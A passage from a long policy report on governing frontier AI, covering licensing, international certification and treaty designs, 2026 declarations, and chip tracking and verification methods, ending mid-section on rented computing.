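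The last requirement conflicts with approval regulation, which makes the applicant prove that its product is safe. Legislators could divide the burden of proof. A developer would have to submit a complete safety case to get a decision, and a regulator that refused a licence would have to justify the refusal in court within, say, 30 days. This would weaken the licence somewhat, because a judge might side with the developer in doubtful cases, but the licence would still be much stronger than a duty to publish a plan.

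Controls on research papers would be harder to defend in court. Mark and Scher explain that courts presume a ban on publication unconstitutional unless the government shows a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to the public. A licensing law is therefore more likely to survive a legal challenge if it covers running and distributing models but exempts scientific articles.

Congress would also have to pass a new law. Under the Supreme Court's major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear permission from Congress before it takes on powers of great economic or political importance, so the Commerce Department could not start licensing AI under an old statute. Mark and Scher advise lawmakers to define what a developer is entitled to and when. An applicant might be entitled only to a fair and timely decision, while a company that already holds a licence could demand a hearing before officials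 revoke it.

### Signs that licensing has become a formality

A licensing regime can keep all its forms and meetings after it has stopped protecting anyone. Regulators may come to serve the companies they supervise, which economists call regulatory capture, or they may simply have too much to do. Outsiders can look for the following signs:

- The regulator approves nearly every application without changes. A low refusal rate alone proves little, because weak applicants may withdraw, but good reviewers at least add conditions.
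- Safety cases from different companies contain the same paragraphs.
- Testers repeat the developer's own tests and get the same results.
- One auditor, known for being quick, gets most of the work, and no auditor ever loses its accreditation.
- Senior officials come from the companies they license and go back to them a year or two later.
- Serious incidents happen with licensed models, and nobody changes the conditions or the tests.
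- No new company has received a licence for years.
- The regulator publishes its approvals but not its reasons.

Some of these signs have innocent explanations. For example, few people understand frontier models, so many competent officials will have worked for a developer. A public inspector could check the regulator more directly by taking the safety case from a real application, removing one essential test, inserting a calculation error and submitting it to see whether the reviewers noticed. If they approved it, the inspector would know that the reviewers had not read it properly.

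## Linking national rules across borders

A licence binds only the developers a government can reach. Suppose a developer expects to lose $100 million in sales while it waits six months for permission to train its next model. If training the model in a country without licences costs an extra $20 million, the developer saves $80 million by moving the work there. The first country can respond by licensing sales as well, so that developers have to follow its rules to sell there. But the developer could still use the model internally in the other country, sell it elsewhere or have its weights stolen.

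Few companies could move abroad quickly. Export controls restrict where they can send advanced chips, a large data centre takes years to build, and many researchers don't want to emigrate. Threatening to leave is still useful to companies, because a legislature that fears losing the industry may weaken its law before any of them has moved. In September 2026 UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned that the world could not afford "a race to the bottom on AI safety", according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026).

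Some harm would cross borders even if no company relocated. Trager, Harack and colleagues point out in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023) that attackers could release a biological agent far from where AI helped design it. They add that running a model takes much less computing than creating it, so many more people can use a dangerous model than can build one. A single country with weak rules could therefore supply such models to all the others.

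A country that slows down alone may also gain very little time. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the two countries paused together but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement urging the U.S. government to back an international initiative, on the grounds that no company or country can slow things down alone.

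### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would judge how well each country regulates civilian AI. This approach, called jurisdictional certification, would work as follows:

1. National regulators and the IAIO agree on minimum safety standards.
2. Each country writes the standards into its own law and gives a regulator the job of applying them, for instance by licensing frontier models, their developers and large data centres.
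3. The IAIO audits the country. It checks whether the law meets the standards and whether the regulator can reliably enforce it.
4. If the country passes, the IAIO certifies it.
5. Certified countries refuse to import AI products whose supply chains involve an uncertified country.
6. They also refuse to export advanced chips, models and other inputs to uncertified countries.

In the weaker version, each member decides whether to adopt the trade restrictions. In the stronger version, a country must put them into its own law to keep its certificate. Punishing a country that breaks an agreement normally takes political will, and every member hopes another will do it. The stronger version makes punishment the default, so members would have to act together to prevent it. It is also harder to launch, and if a country with a very large market left, other members might follow.

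Aviation already works roughly this way. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits how well countries oversee their airlines, but it does not ground airlines itself. If the American aviation authority finds that a country falls short of the international standards, it can ban that country's airlines from the United States. China accepts foreign flight crews' licences only if they meet the same standards.

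Certifying countries instead of companies makes it easier to protect secrets. American and Chinese laboratories would be reluctant to admit inspectors who might report to their rivals in the other country. Trager and colleagues mention a widespread belief that some states used the International Atomic Energy Agency to learn technological secrets. Under their scheme, a company shows its models only to its national regulator, and the International AI Organization (IAIO) examines the regulator. National officials can also respond to a violation without waiting for an international decision. Governments without enough experts could ask the IAIO to monitor companies for them.

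The disadvantage is that the IAIO would learn about most companies second-hand. A government could run a regulator that looks strict but overlooks one favoured laboratory. The Financial Action Task Force, which assesses countries' defences against money laundering, tries to avoid this problem by checking 11 practical outcomes as well as the laws. The IAIO could do the same, but it would have less to observe because a well-hidden training run leaves no victims who might complain.

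The pressure that trade restrictions put on a country to join depends on who has already joined. For example, a country's weak rules might attract $1 billion a year in extra AI investment, while it exports $5 billion of AI products a year. If certified countries buy 10% of these exports, staying out costs it $500 million a year, so it keeps its weak rules. If they buy more than 20%, it does better by joining. A few large markets are therefore more valuable as founding members than dozens of small ones.

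Some evidence supports linking the rules to trade. Trager and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Steven Hoffman and colleagues, who found that most international treaties had failed to produce their intended effects, but that treaties with a trade component were much more likely to succeed.

A ban on AI imports would be much harder to enforce than a ban on aircraft because customs officers can't see software arriving over the internet. Taken literally, a rule about supply chains would also cover a shirt whose manufacturer used an uncertified chatbot to plan deliveries, so members would have to limit the rule to AI services and products that contain a model. The scheme also leaves out AI that governments build for their armed forces and intelligence services. Trager and colleagues expect military agreements to take longer, but under this exemption a government could avoid IAIO oversight of a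 dangerous project by moving it to the armed forces.

### Four institutions built around chips

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, a paper he put online in 2025, relies on chips as the incentive. He describes four institutions:

- Domestic regulation would begin with notice of large training runs and could lead to official approval before training and again before release.
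- An International AI Agency would harmonise and monitor the domestic rules. It would also promote research and share the benefits of AI.
- A Secure Chips Agreement would allow only countries that comply with the agency's safeguards to import the most advanced chips.
- A partnership between companies, the United States and its allies would carry out frontier training in highly secure facilities.

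Belfield models the agency and the chip agreement on nuclear diplomacy. He argues that the AI supply chain is even more concentrated than the nuclear one. Each of the dual-use goods that nuclear suppliers control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, whereas many steps in making AI chips are each carried out by only one to three companies. A ban on chip exports is also easier to apply than a ban on AI imports, because chips are physical objects that must be shipped.

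The plan depends on frontier training continuing to need enormous numbers of chips. Belfield concedes that the plan would be much less compelling if developers found far more efficient methods or learned to train models across many small sites. A country that makes its own advanced chips also has less reason to join.

The partnership is riskier than the other three institutions. A joint project might be under less pressure to cut corners than competing companies are, and it could afford better security. But its members would be the United States and its allies, and agreements with adversaries would come only in the last phase. China might reasonably see the early phases as an attempt to win the race, and speed up its own work. The other institutions can work without the partnership, so governments could leave it out.

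### A narrow treaty with three layers

Daniel Stauffacher of the ICT4Peace Foundation in Geneva asks what countries actually need to agree on. In *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (Stauffacher, 2026), published in July, he takes his model from banking. After the financial crisis of 2008, governments agreed on shared standards for banks whose failure would endanger the whole world's finances. Each country continued to supervise its other banks as it liked. Stauffacher would divide AI governance in a similar way:

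1. A binding core covers loss of control over the most advanced systems and the misuse of AI for biological, cyber or military harm.
2. Voluntary technical cooperation produces common test methods, formats for incident reports and model documentation.
3. Countries decide everything else for themselves, including rules on content, data and industrial policy.

The treaty's binding core would apply only to systems that exceeded a threshold of 10^26 to 10^27 training operations and had also shown capabilities well beyond the previous state of the art. Requiring both keeps the treaty narrow but leaves gaps. A developer that reached a dangerous capability with 5 × 10^25 operations would be exempt. The second developer to reach it might also be exempt, because its model would only match the state of the art. Negotiators could fix this by covering any model above a fixed level of dangerous capability,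 however it compared with earlier ones.

Stauffacher thinks most countries would reject even a narrow treaty if it seemed that those with the technology were trying to keep others from getting it. He cites a UN finding that 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, are party to none of the major international AI governance initiatives. Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), countries that renounced nuclear weapons were promised help with peaceful nuclear technology, and many feel they never got enough. Stauffacher therefore wants access to AI to be "real, funded, and early". Development banks would pay for shared regional computing and for open models that countries can adapt to their own languages and needs.

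Paying for access is a fair way to win support, but it could undermine the treaty's purpose if the open models became dangerous, because anyone could remove their safeguards, including people in countries that had never signed. The bargain works best if the models that governments fund and publish stay well below the level the binding core covers. Smaller models are good enough for translation, farming advice and many other uses.

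### A treaty against superintelligence

The most restrictive design comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that has long warned about superintelligent AI. Scher and colleagues would ban anyone from building such a system until researchers know how to do so safely, which might take decades. The 2025 text of *An International Agreement* defines superintelligence as AI capable enough to "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity".

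Because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained, the draft uses caps on training compute:

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training with up to 10^22 operations | Free of approval and oversight |
| Training with 10^22 to 10^24 operations | Advance report with code and data; written approval from American and Chinese inspectors; approved techniques only |
| Training with more than 10^24 operations | Forbidden |
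| Further training of an existing model with more than 10^23 operations | Forbidden |

These caps are very low. The ten thousand chips that need almost four months for 10^26 operations would reach 10^24 in about 28 hours. DeepSeek's V3 used more than three times that many operations, and between 50 and 100 models had exceeded the cap by mid-2025. People could keep using those models, but developers could no longer improve them much.

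Article IV also lets the treaty's technical body exempt particular activities, such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology, as well as any other activities that its Director-General considers safe. An exempted training run may exceed 10^24 operations if the technical body supervises it. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations may get a presumption of approval. The exception for "other activities" is broad enough to cover almost anything, so the main protection against abuse is that the United States and China can each veto an exemption.

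Their veto would extend to everything else the technical body does, because the two countries would be the first members of the Executive Council, which would decide by consensus. In an emergency, the Director-General could change the caps immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, needs a special arrangement because China doesn't recognise it as a state. Taiwan isn't a party to the NPT, but it admits IAEA inspectors under an agreement with the agency and the United States, and the MIRI researchers suggest something similar for AI.

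Caps on compute alone would not be enough. If efficiency kept tripling each year, in four years a training run of 10^24 operations would achieve what takes 8.1 × 10^25 today. The draft therefore also restricts research into better training methods. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they see no other way to make the caps last. They also worry about sudden advances, citing an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, or about two years' progress at the usual rate.

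A ban this broad is justified only if superintelligence is close and likely to be catastrophic. If it is decades away, the world would give up many useful models for little gain. Scher and colleagues reply that even a 10% chance of human extinction is a far greater risk than governments accept from any other technology. They concede that no government is ready to sign such a treaty, and suggest starting with transparency measures.

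### How the designs compare

| Design | Members | What it forbids | Incentive to join | Answer to a state that stays out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trager and colleagues | Countries whose regulation passes an audit | AI development below agreed safety standards | Trade with other members | Bans on its AI products and on exports of chips and models to it |
| Belfield | Countries that accept the agency's safeguards | Frontier training without oversight | Advanced chips | No advanced chips |
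| Stauffacher | As many UN members as possible | Extreme risks from systems above a high threshold | Help with computing and open models | Persuasion |
| Scher and colleagues | The United States, China and as many others as possible | Training above 10^24 operations and research toward superintelligence | Safety from other countries' AI; infrastructure for permitted uses | No AI chips, then sanctions, then stronger measures |

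The more an international agreement forbids, the more countries need to join for it to work. If France joined a certification scheme and Brazil didn't, French standards would still protect French users from French companies. But a ban on superintelligence fails completely if even one country builds it.

### If a major AI power refuses to join

Suppose a country with several frontier developers, a large home market and nuclear weapons rejects all four proposals, arguing that foreigners have no right to restrict its companies.

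Under jurisdictional certification, members would stop buying AI products from a country outside the scheme and stop selling it chips. Its companies would lose foreign customers but keep those at home, and its government might retaliate against other goods. Exporters in member countries would then press their own governments to make exceptions. If members refused, the scheme would still prevent a race to the bottom among them. It would do little about accidents and attacks that began in the outside country, and people in member countries could still download any open-weight models that its companies published.

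Belfield's chip agreement could slow the country down. If its own factories could supply only a tenth of the computing power it would otherwise have had, and efficiency improved threefold a year, it would reach a given capability about two years late. Members could use that time to repair software and prepare their health services. The delay would be shorter if smugglers brought in chips, and longer if efficiency improved more slowly.

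This result depends on which country refuses. China still has to import some of the best chips and chip-making machines, so cutting off its supply would hurt it. The United States controls much of the technology that goes into the chips. If it refused to join, the other countries would be trying to cut off one of their own main suppliers, and it could easily cut them off instead. Belfield's plan is therefore mainly a way to influence countries other than the United States.

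Stauffacher's treaty would have the least effect on a country that refuses to join. Its main incentive is help with access, which a country with its own frontier developers doesn't need. The members could still fund open models and agree on emergency procedures. The country outside the treaty might stay in the voluntary layer, because its companies would benefit from common tests and warnings. Its participation would help after a serious incident, when governments need to know whom to call and how to interpret each other's reports.

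The MIRI treaty proposed in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* depends on both the United States and China, so it would fail before it began if either refused to join. If another power refused, the members would deny it chips and impose sanctions. Scher and colleagues would then allow countries to "escalate to other means at their disposal" against a project to build superintelligence. Against a nuclear-armed state, such measures could start a war, and the members might have to decide whether to use them before they knew how close the project was to succeeding.

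None of the designs can force a determined great power to comply, so there is good reason to begin with rules that benefit members even if others stay out. Trager and colleagues suggest that a small group could start the scheme and expand it later. An existing group would also give reluctant countries a reason to negotiate, since the rules might otherwise develop without them.

### What governments agreed to in 2026

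No government has adopted any of the four designs. Several have signed declarations, which cost much less.

The Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, and the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) on 21 September. Its 22 signatories came from 20 countries and the European Commission, and included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Kenya and Singapore. The Call asks companies to submit their models to mandatory testing before deployment and to independent evaluation. It asks governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. It also asks UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses capability thresholds.

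Støre compared this institution to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The Call itself is not binding. Hindustan Times (2026) points out that it creates no agency, sets no thresholds and establishes no global testing regime, and that the United States, China, Britain and France did not sign it. It is also odd to ask companies for mandatory tests, since only governments can make tests mandatory. The leaders who signed could introduce laws requiring tests at home without waiting for the UN.

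France held its own meeting on 9 November. President Emmanuel Macron brought together about 50 political leaders, executives and researchers by video, including U.S. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. According to Arab 48's *مخاوف من فقدان السيطرة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026), six countries signed the resulting statement: France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain. Global News also lists Japan among the supporters. Britain and the United States took part but were not among the six.

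Unlike the Call, the Paris statement has companies among its signatories. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French company Mistral AI pledged to disclose known risks, support independent evaluations and develop ways to shut down their models. Non-sensitive results would go into a public repository in a standard format so that people could compare models. The signatories also want early warnings of serious cyber incidents and of AI systems escaping control.

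These promises are useful, especially the repository, because companies now describe their tests in whatever form they like. But they are not legally binding, and Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the French presidency announced neither a timetable nor penalties. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor in Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against the contents but that the promises would never work without regulators to follow them up. Britain may make the next attempt. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, intends to make AI a priority when the country chairs the G20 in 2027.

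The United States did sign the San Francisco Declaration later in November, together with the United Arab Emirates and eight other countries. The National describes it as a commitment to protect the sensitive technologies, critical infrastructure and supply chains that AI depends on. Better security could make it harder to steal a model's weights. But the declaration mainly secures AI against outsiders, while the Call and the Paris statement aim to prevent AI from harming people. The declaration is a political commitment, and the newspaper mentions no inspections, penalties, or requirements to test a model or delay its release.

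The talks between the United States and China have a smaller agenda but include the two countries that matter most. Senior officials met on 20 September and pledged further talks on AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. After Trump and Xi met that week, Washington announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The next exchange is due by November. China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement, according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026).

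The dialogue commits the two governments to talking but doesn't restrict what their companies can train. An incident channel could still prevent a disaster. If an American model broke into a Chinese power company during a test, Beijing might take it for an attack by the U.S. government. A quick call with technical evidence would make retaliation less likely. The Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow opened in 1963, nine years before the first treaty limiting the two countries' nuclear arsenals.

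Many governments would struggle to carry out even these modest promises. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), from the China-based World Internet Conference, assessed 24 countries using public information up to the end of August. Most had the necessary institutions but were weaker at testing models and verifying compliance. At most seven, or fewer than 30%, had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. A body like the IAIO would probably have to refuse most of them a certificate at first, or set a very low standard.

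The same publication gives some reason for optimism. Its contributors, who include European researchers and staff of Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent, recommend coordinated testing, verification and incident reporting. These are close to the requests in the Call, although China didn't sign it. The contributors don't represent any government, though, and they define frontier AI by its capabilities rather than by a fixed compute threshold. Negotiators who wanted a cap like MIRI's would have to resolve that difference.

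### Objections to international control

American opponents argue that their elected government should decide what American companies may build. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected all attempts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. Under the MIRI draft, for example, a Chinese inspector could stop a company in Texas from training a fairly small model. A treaty would also need a two-thirds vote in the U.S. Senate, so 34 senators could block it.

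Defenders of international rules reply that the limits would be mutual, so an American inspector could stop a company in Shanghai too. The United States accepted similar intrusions when it ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention, and in 1998 Congress passed a law to make American companies comply. Stauffacher adds that agreeing to avoid a global catastrophe hardly restricts a country's development, because the catastrophe would end that development anyway. This argument answers an objection to the treaty's goal, but a senator could share the goal and still refuse to let a foreign official decide how to reach it. Jurisdictional certification is a better answer, because only American officials would license American companies.

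Other countries have their own sovereignty problem, because without international rules, the countries that host the leading developers decide for them. In mid-2026 the U.S. government restricted several frontier models with few published rules. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended two models entirely for several weeks to comply with export controls. A foreign hospital or bank that relied on them had no say in the decision and no way to appeal it.

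A common American worry is that a pause would let China take the lead. This is a strong argument against the United States pausing alone, which would gain little time. It applies less to a treaty that binds both countries equally, and some experts want one modelled on nuclear arms control, in which each side can check that the other complies. But the leader would still lose more than the follower from an equal freeze, and Scher and colleagues admit that the United States would give up its lead under their agreement. Americans would have to decide whether a lead of some months is worth more than protection from an accident in a Chinese laboratory.

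Some leading American companies don't think international control would simply benefit China. In June 2026 OpenAI called for an international organisation that could make coordinated action possible, "including slowing frontier development when needed", according to Gizmodo. Anthropic had made a similar statement a week earlier. Small developers might reasonably suspect that established companies would benefit from a slowdown that preserved their position. But the companies may be sincere, since either would fall behind if it slowed down much and its rivals didn't.

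Critics also fear a powerful international body that voters cannot remove. The officials who track chips and approve training runs would learn much about the world's most valuable companies. A dictator could use the same controls at home to find out who was training an independent model. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments could abuse their proposal in this way. They reply that the present course is more dangerous, because one to ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence with minimal public oversight.

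Their reply is convincing only if somebody is likely to build a controllable superintelligence soon. If not, the treaty would concentrate power to prevent a concentration that might never happen. The two vetoes restrain the technical body, but they don't stop Washington and Beijing from agreeing to exempt their own favoured projects while holding everyone else to the caps.

A more representative board would help. In the Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies timber, environmental, social and economic groups have equal voting power. Trager and colleagues want the IAIO's board to include technical experts, civil society and countries without frontier developers. But powerful countries may refuse to join a body where other members can outvote them, or insist on permanent seats or votes weighted by the size of their economies. One possible compromise is the IAEA's system, which guarantees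 ten board seats to the members most advanced in nuclear technology and fills the rest in other ways.

The other protection is to give the international body less to decide. An organisation that audits national regulators and publishes its findings needs no power over individual companies or researchers. A developer that disagreed with its regulator could still appeal to a court in its own country, and voters could replace the government that wrote the law. These safeguards are weakest in dictatorships, where the courts and the regulator answer to the same people. An international auditor should examine those countries most closely, but they are also the most likely to restrict its access.

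## Tracking chips and verifying compliance

Most proposals for verification, which means checking whether a company or country follows a rule, start with chips. Laboratories need chips, and outsiders can often count them even if a government keeps foreign inspectors out of its laboratories.

### Why chips are the favoured choke point

Nobody can copy a chip the way a thief can copy a model's weights, so a laboratory that needs 10,000 chips has to obtain all 10,000. Ansari (2026) argues in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that computing power is easier to govern than the other ingredients of AI because outsiders can detect it, suppliers can withhold it, and regulators can measure it.

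In 2023 the world had fewer than two dozen factories for chips with features below 14 nanometres. Only three firms made the most advanced chips: TSMC in Taiwan, which dominated, Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States. All three buy their most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits, from the Dutch company ASML. Rules that bind these firms affect nearly every frontier developer.

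A regulator can learn from a chip count what a laboratory could do, but needs further checks to find out what it is actually doing.

### Six checks, starting with the readiest

Ansari reviewed 20 ways of using hardware to monitor AI developers, verify their claims or enforce limits, and rated how close each one is to use. The ratings are one author's reading of the published literature, so they are best taken as a rough order. These six matter most:

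| Check | What it reveals | What it misses | Readiness | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud records and customer checks | Who rents how many chips, and for how long | Chips that developers own; orders split between providers | Records exist; identity checks need some work | Owners, key staff, stated purpose |
| Workload classification | Whether a job looks like AI training | Disguised jobs | Ready if customers cooperate | Patterns of power and network use |
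| On-site inspection | Which chips are in a building and how they are connected | Undeclared sites; changes between visits | Ready | Potentially everything in the building |
| Chip register | Who should have each chip | Unregistered chips; false entries | A few years at most | How much computing each buyer has |
| Location check | Roughly where a chip is | Who uses it remotely, and for what | Software close to ready | The sites of data centres, perhaps military ones |
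| Usage limits in hardware | How much a chip has computed | Chips already sold | Needs research | Total use, or more in some designs |

Cloud companies already record chip-hours, power and bandwidth for billing. They could also verify customers' identities, as banks do, and raise a warning when a customer's chip-hours approach a legal threshold, all without looking at anybody's code. But customers could evade the threshold by splitting a large job between companies, much as money launderers split deposits. The open language model BLOOM took 5.8 × 10^23 operations to train, which its developers could in theory have passed off as 58 unrelated jobs of 10^22 operations each. The companies would have to compare their records to notice this.

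Workload classification uses software to infer what kind of job a customer is running from the job's use of power, memory and the network. Classifiers trained on data from a computing cluster at MIT recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. At that accuracy, a provider that ran 100,000 large jobs a year would misclassify about 5,000 of them. Nobody has systematically tested the method on customers who try to fool it.

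Inspectors need time and permission to visit a data centre, but no new technology. Between visits, they can monitor electricity meters and infrared images. Training BLOOM drew a steady load of about 150 kilowatts, and frontier training uses far more. But a climate simulation can produce similar meter readings, and no published study gives the rate of false alarms.

Inspection reveals the most sensitive information, so researchers are working on ways to verify a training run without handing over the model. In one method, the developer saves a copy of the weights at regular intervals. The inspector picks two successive copies, repeats the training steps from the first and checks whether the result matches the second. This could be done on computers that both sides trust, so the weights would never go to a rival country. Nobody has yet made the method both secure and efficient enough for frontier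 models.

A chip register would give every advanced chip an identity number at the factory and track it until it is destroyed. The register would record where each chip should be, and a location check would test whether it is there. In this check, a server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back, and the server measures the delay. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. A chip smuggled to Hong Kong, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, could not answer a server in Singapore in less than 17 milliseconds. Slow connections can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but never nearer. To fake the chip's location, a smuggler would have to extract the secret key and answer from another machine in the right place.

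Location checks are cheap. One estimate that Ansari cites is under $1 million over several years for a network of several dozen servers.

Limits inside the chip are much further off. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, already counts its own operations, but its engineers added the counters for debugging, and the chip's owner can access them through its firmware. In a more secure design, 10,000 tiny circuits on each chip would stop working unless they regularly received a new cryptographic licence. Each circuit would need 40,000 transistors, so together they would take up 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion. Ansari doubts that circuits so small could also resist attackers who measure a chip's power use or disturb its voltage. In a less strict design, a chip with an expired licence would slow to 1% of its normal speed.

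These chips don't need to be unbreakable. A well-equipped state can cut open a chip and rewire it, but it can't do this to thousands of them. Ansari argues that the hardware should make cheating more expensive than compliance for companies and criminals, and that tampering by a state should leave marks an inspector can find. A back door inserted at the factory is more dangerous, because every chip in the production run would have it.

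### Domestic rules first and treaties last

The checks that a treaty needs most are mostly the ones that are furthest from ready. Ansari therefore proposes to build verification in three layers:

1. Domestic: each country uses cloud records, identity checks, workload classification and compute licences. Countries could agree on common standards and review one another, as they do against money laundering.
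2. Bilateral: pairs of countries add export controls, location checks and controls on chip-making equipment.
3. Multilateral: a treaty body adds inspections, usage meters in the chips and proof of how developers trained their models.

Ansari argues that waiting for an ideal treaty would leave a dangerous gap while AI is improving fastest. The early layers are also useful preparation for a treaty, because a treaty body can only audit a register that already exists.

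Ansari says nuclear governance grew in the same order, but the United States and the Soviet Union first limited their own arsenals in 1972, four years after countries began signing the multilateral Non-Proliferation Treaty. The argument doesn't depend on this precedent, however.

Requiring usage limits in chips depends on how long a few firms go on making all the best ones, because that lets governments demand new features. Ansari expects this leverage to last until about 2032 on pessimistic assumptions and 2036 on optimistic ones. Usage limits would take 18 months to 4 years to develop, and another 4 years to become common. If the work began in early 2027, they would be widespread between mid-2032 and early 2035, which could be too late. Ansari wants governments to pay for the research now but not to pass laws that assume it has succeeded.

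### How large a hidden cluster must be

The number of chips that a secret training run needs is easy to calculate:

chips = operations ÷ (speed × utilisation × seconds)

Utilisation is the share of a chip's top speed that goes into useful work. MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* assumes a utilisation of 50%. The top speed of an H100 can be calculated from American export rules, which rate chips by "total processing performance" (TPP), roughly their speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number they process. A threshold of 12,000,000 TPP corresponds to about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), so one H100 has a TPP of about 16,000. With 16-bit numbers, that is about 10^15 operations per second.

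At that rate, 10^26 operations take 2 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 2.3 million chip-days:

| Size of training run | Chips for 30 days | Chips for 100 days | Chips for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 operations | 77,000 | 23,000 | 6,300 |
| 10^25 operations | 7,700 | 2,300 | 630 |
| 10^24 operations | 770 | 230 | 63 |

A developer in no hurry can therefore hide a much smaller cluster. But even 6,300 chips are a lot, and a secret project that takes a year may finish behind its rivals.

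In 2025, 16 H100s cost about $500,000, so the 23,000 chips for a 100-day run would cost around $720 million. With servers and cooling, they would draw about 30 megawatts, as much as 25,000 American homes. A private company would find it very hard to hide that demand from its electricity supplier, though a state might hide it inside a military base or beside a smelter.

Regulators can easily set the threshold for regulating chip clusters in the wrong place. President Biden's 2023 order required reports on clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second, which is about 100,000 H100s. A cluster of 23,000 H100s would have been exempt from this requirement, although the order had a separate threshold for training runs. The MIRI draft sets a far lower limit, forbidding more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, outside monitored buildings. Sixteen H100s would need about four years to reach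 the draft's cap of 10^24 operations.

As training becomes more efficient, developers need fewer chips to get the same result. If efficiency triples every year, a developer that wants to match what 10^26 operations achieve today in a 100-day training run will need 7,700 chips a year from now, 2,600 in two years and 860 in three. Faster chips would reduce these numbers further.

Spreading the training over many sites takes at least as many chips, and usually more, because chips sit idle while they wait for data from far away. If this halves utilisation, the developer now needs 46,000 chips, but it can put them in 62 buildings with about 750 each. Each building would draw about one megawatt, as many ordinary commercial buildings do, so meters and satellites would be of little use. A register would work better, since 46,000 chips would still be missing from their recorded locations. But if it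 listed 5 million chips, the missing ones would be less than 1% of the total, and auditors would notice only if the register's other errors were smaller than that.

Start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. In one project, INTELLECT-1, the computers exchanged results only once every 38 minutes. It is still unclear whether this approach can keep up with frontier training. Ansari cites a sceptic, Mueller, who thinks AI computing is just distributed computing, so nobody could control it without controlling all distributed computing. Mueller is probably right about small models, but he is much less persuasive about training runs that need tens of thousands of specialised chips, wherever the chips are.

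### Lessons from American export licensing

The United States has tried to control exports of advanced chips since 2022, so its experience is the best available evidence on enforcement. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues the licences.

#### Approvals for Chinese buyers

Until January 2026, BIS presumed it would deny licenses to export Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China. A rule in the Federal Register (2026) replaced this presumption with case-by-case review. The exporter must certify that the number of chips it sends to China will be at most half the number it has shipped to American customers. An independent American laboratory must test samples before export. The buyer must screen its remote users, and the applicant must list any users who are based in China or seven other places, or who are owned by companies from those places. Under these conditions,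 the chips are checked before export, but compliance afterwards is verified through paperwork.

The public learned the results only in November, when the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee used a power in the export control law to release the licence records (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License*, 2026). Chinese companies had sought 3.4 million chips between December 2025 and May 2026, and BIS had approved 879,000, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026). About 31% of the approved chips were for Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD, all on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies. If each ran at the speed of an H100, 879,000 chips could complete 38 simultaneous training runs of 10^26 operations in 100 days.

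No approved chips had shipped by May, however, and a Commerce official told the committee in July that shipments had begun but were very few. Nvidia says it has since stopped sending H200s to China. Commerce defends the January rule, saying it adds significant national security requirements.

Someone looking only at licences would think the controls had largely collapsed, even though deliveries suggested they had held. A verifier therefore needs shipping records within weeks, as well as licences. The episode also shows that one government can relax a choke point with a single rule, without asking the other countries that rely on it.

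#### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company and major Nvidia customer, faced allegations that it had helped supply restricted chips to China. According to a *New York Times* account summarised by Lau and colleagues, Commerce Department agents investigated the company for months on suspicion of smuggling, until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them. The case then went to the Justice Department in late 2025. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. On 23 November 2026, Commerce put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies on its Entity List, which restricts what exporters may send them.

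A year is longer than almost any training run. With routine location checks, the agents could have known on the first day whether the chips were where Megaspeed had declared them, though not whether anyone had broken the law.

#### Rented computing

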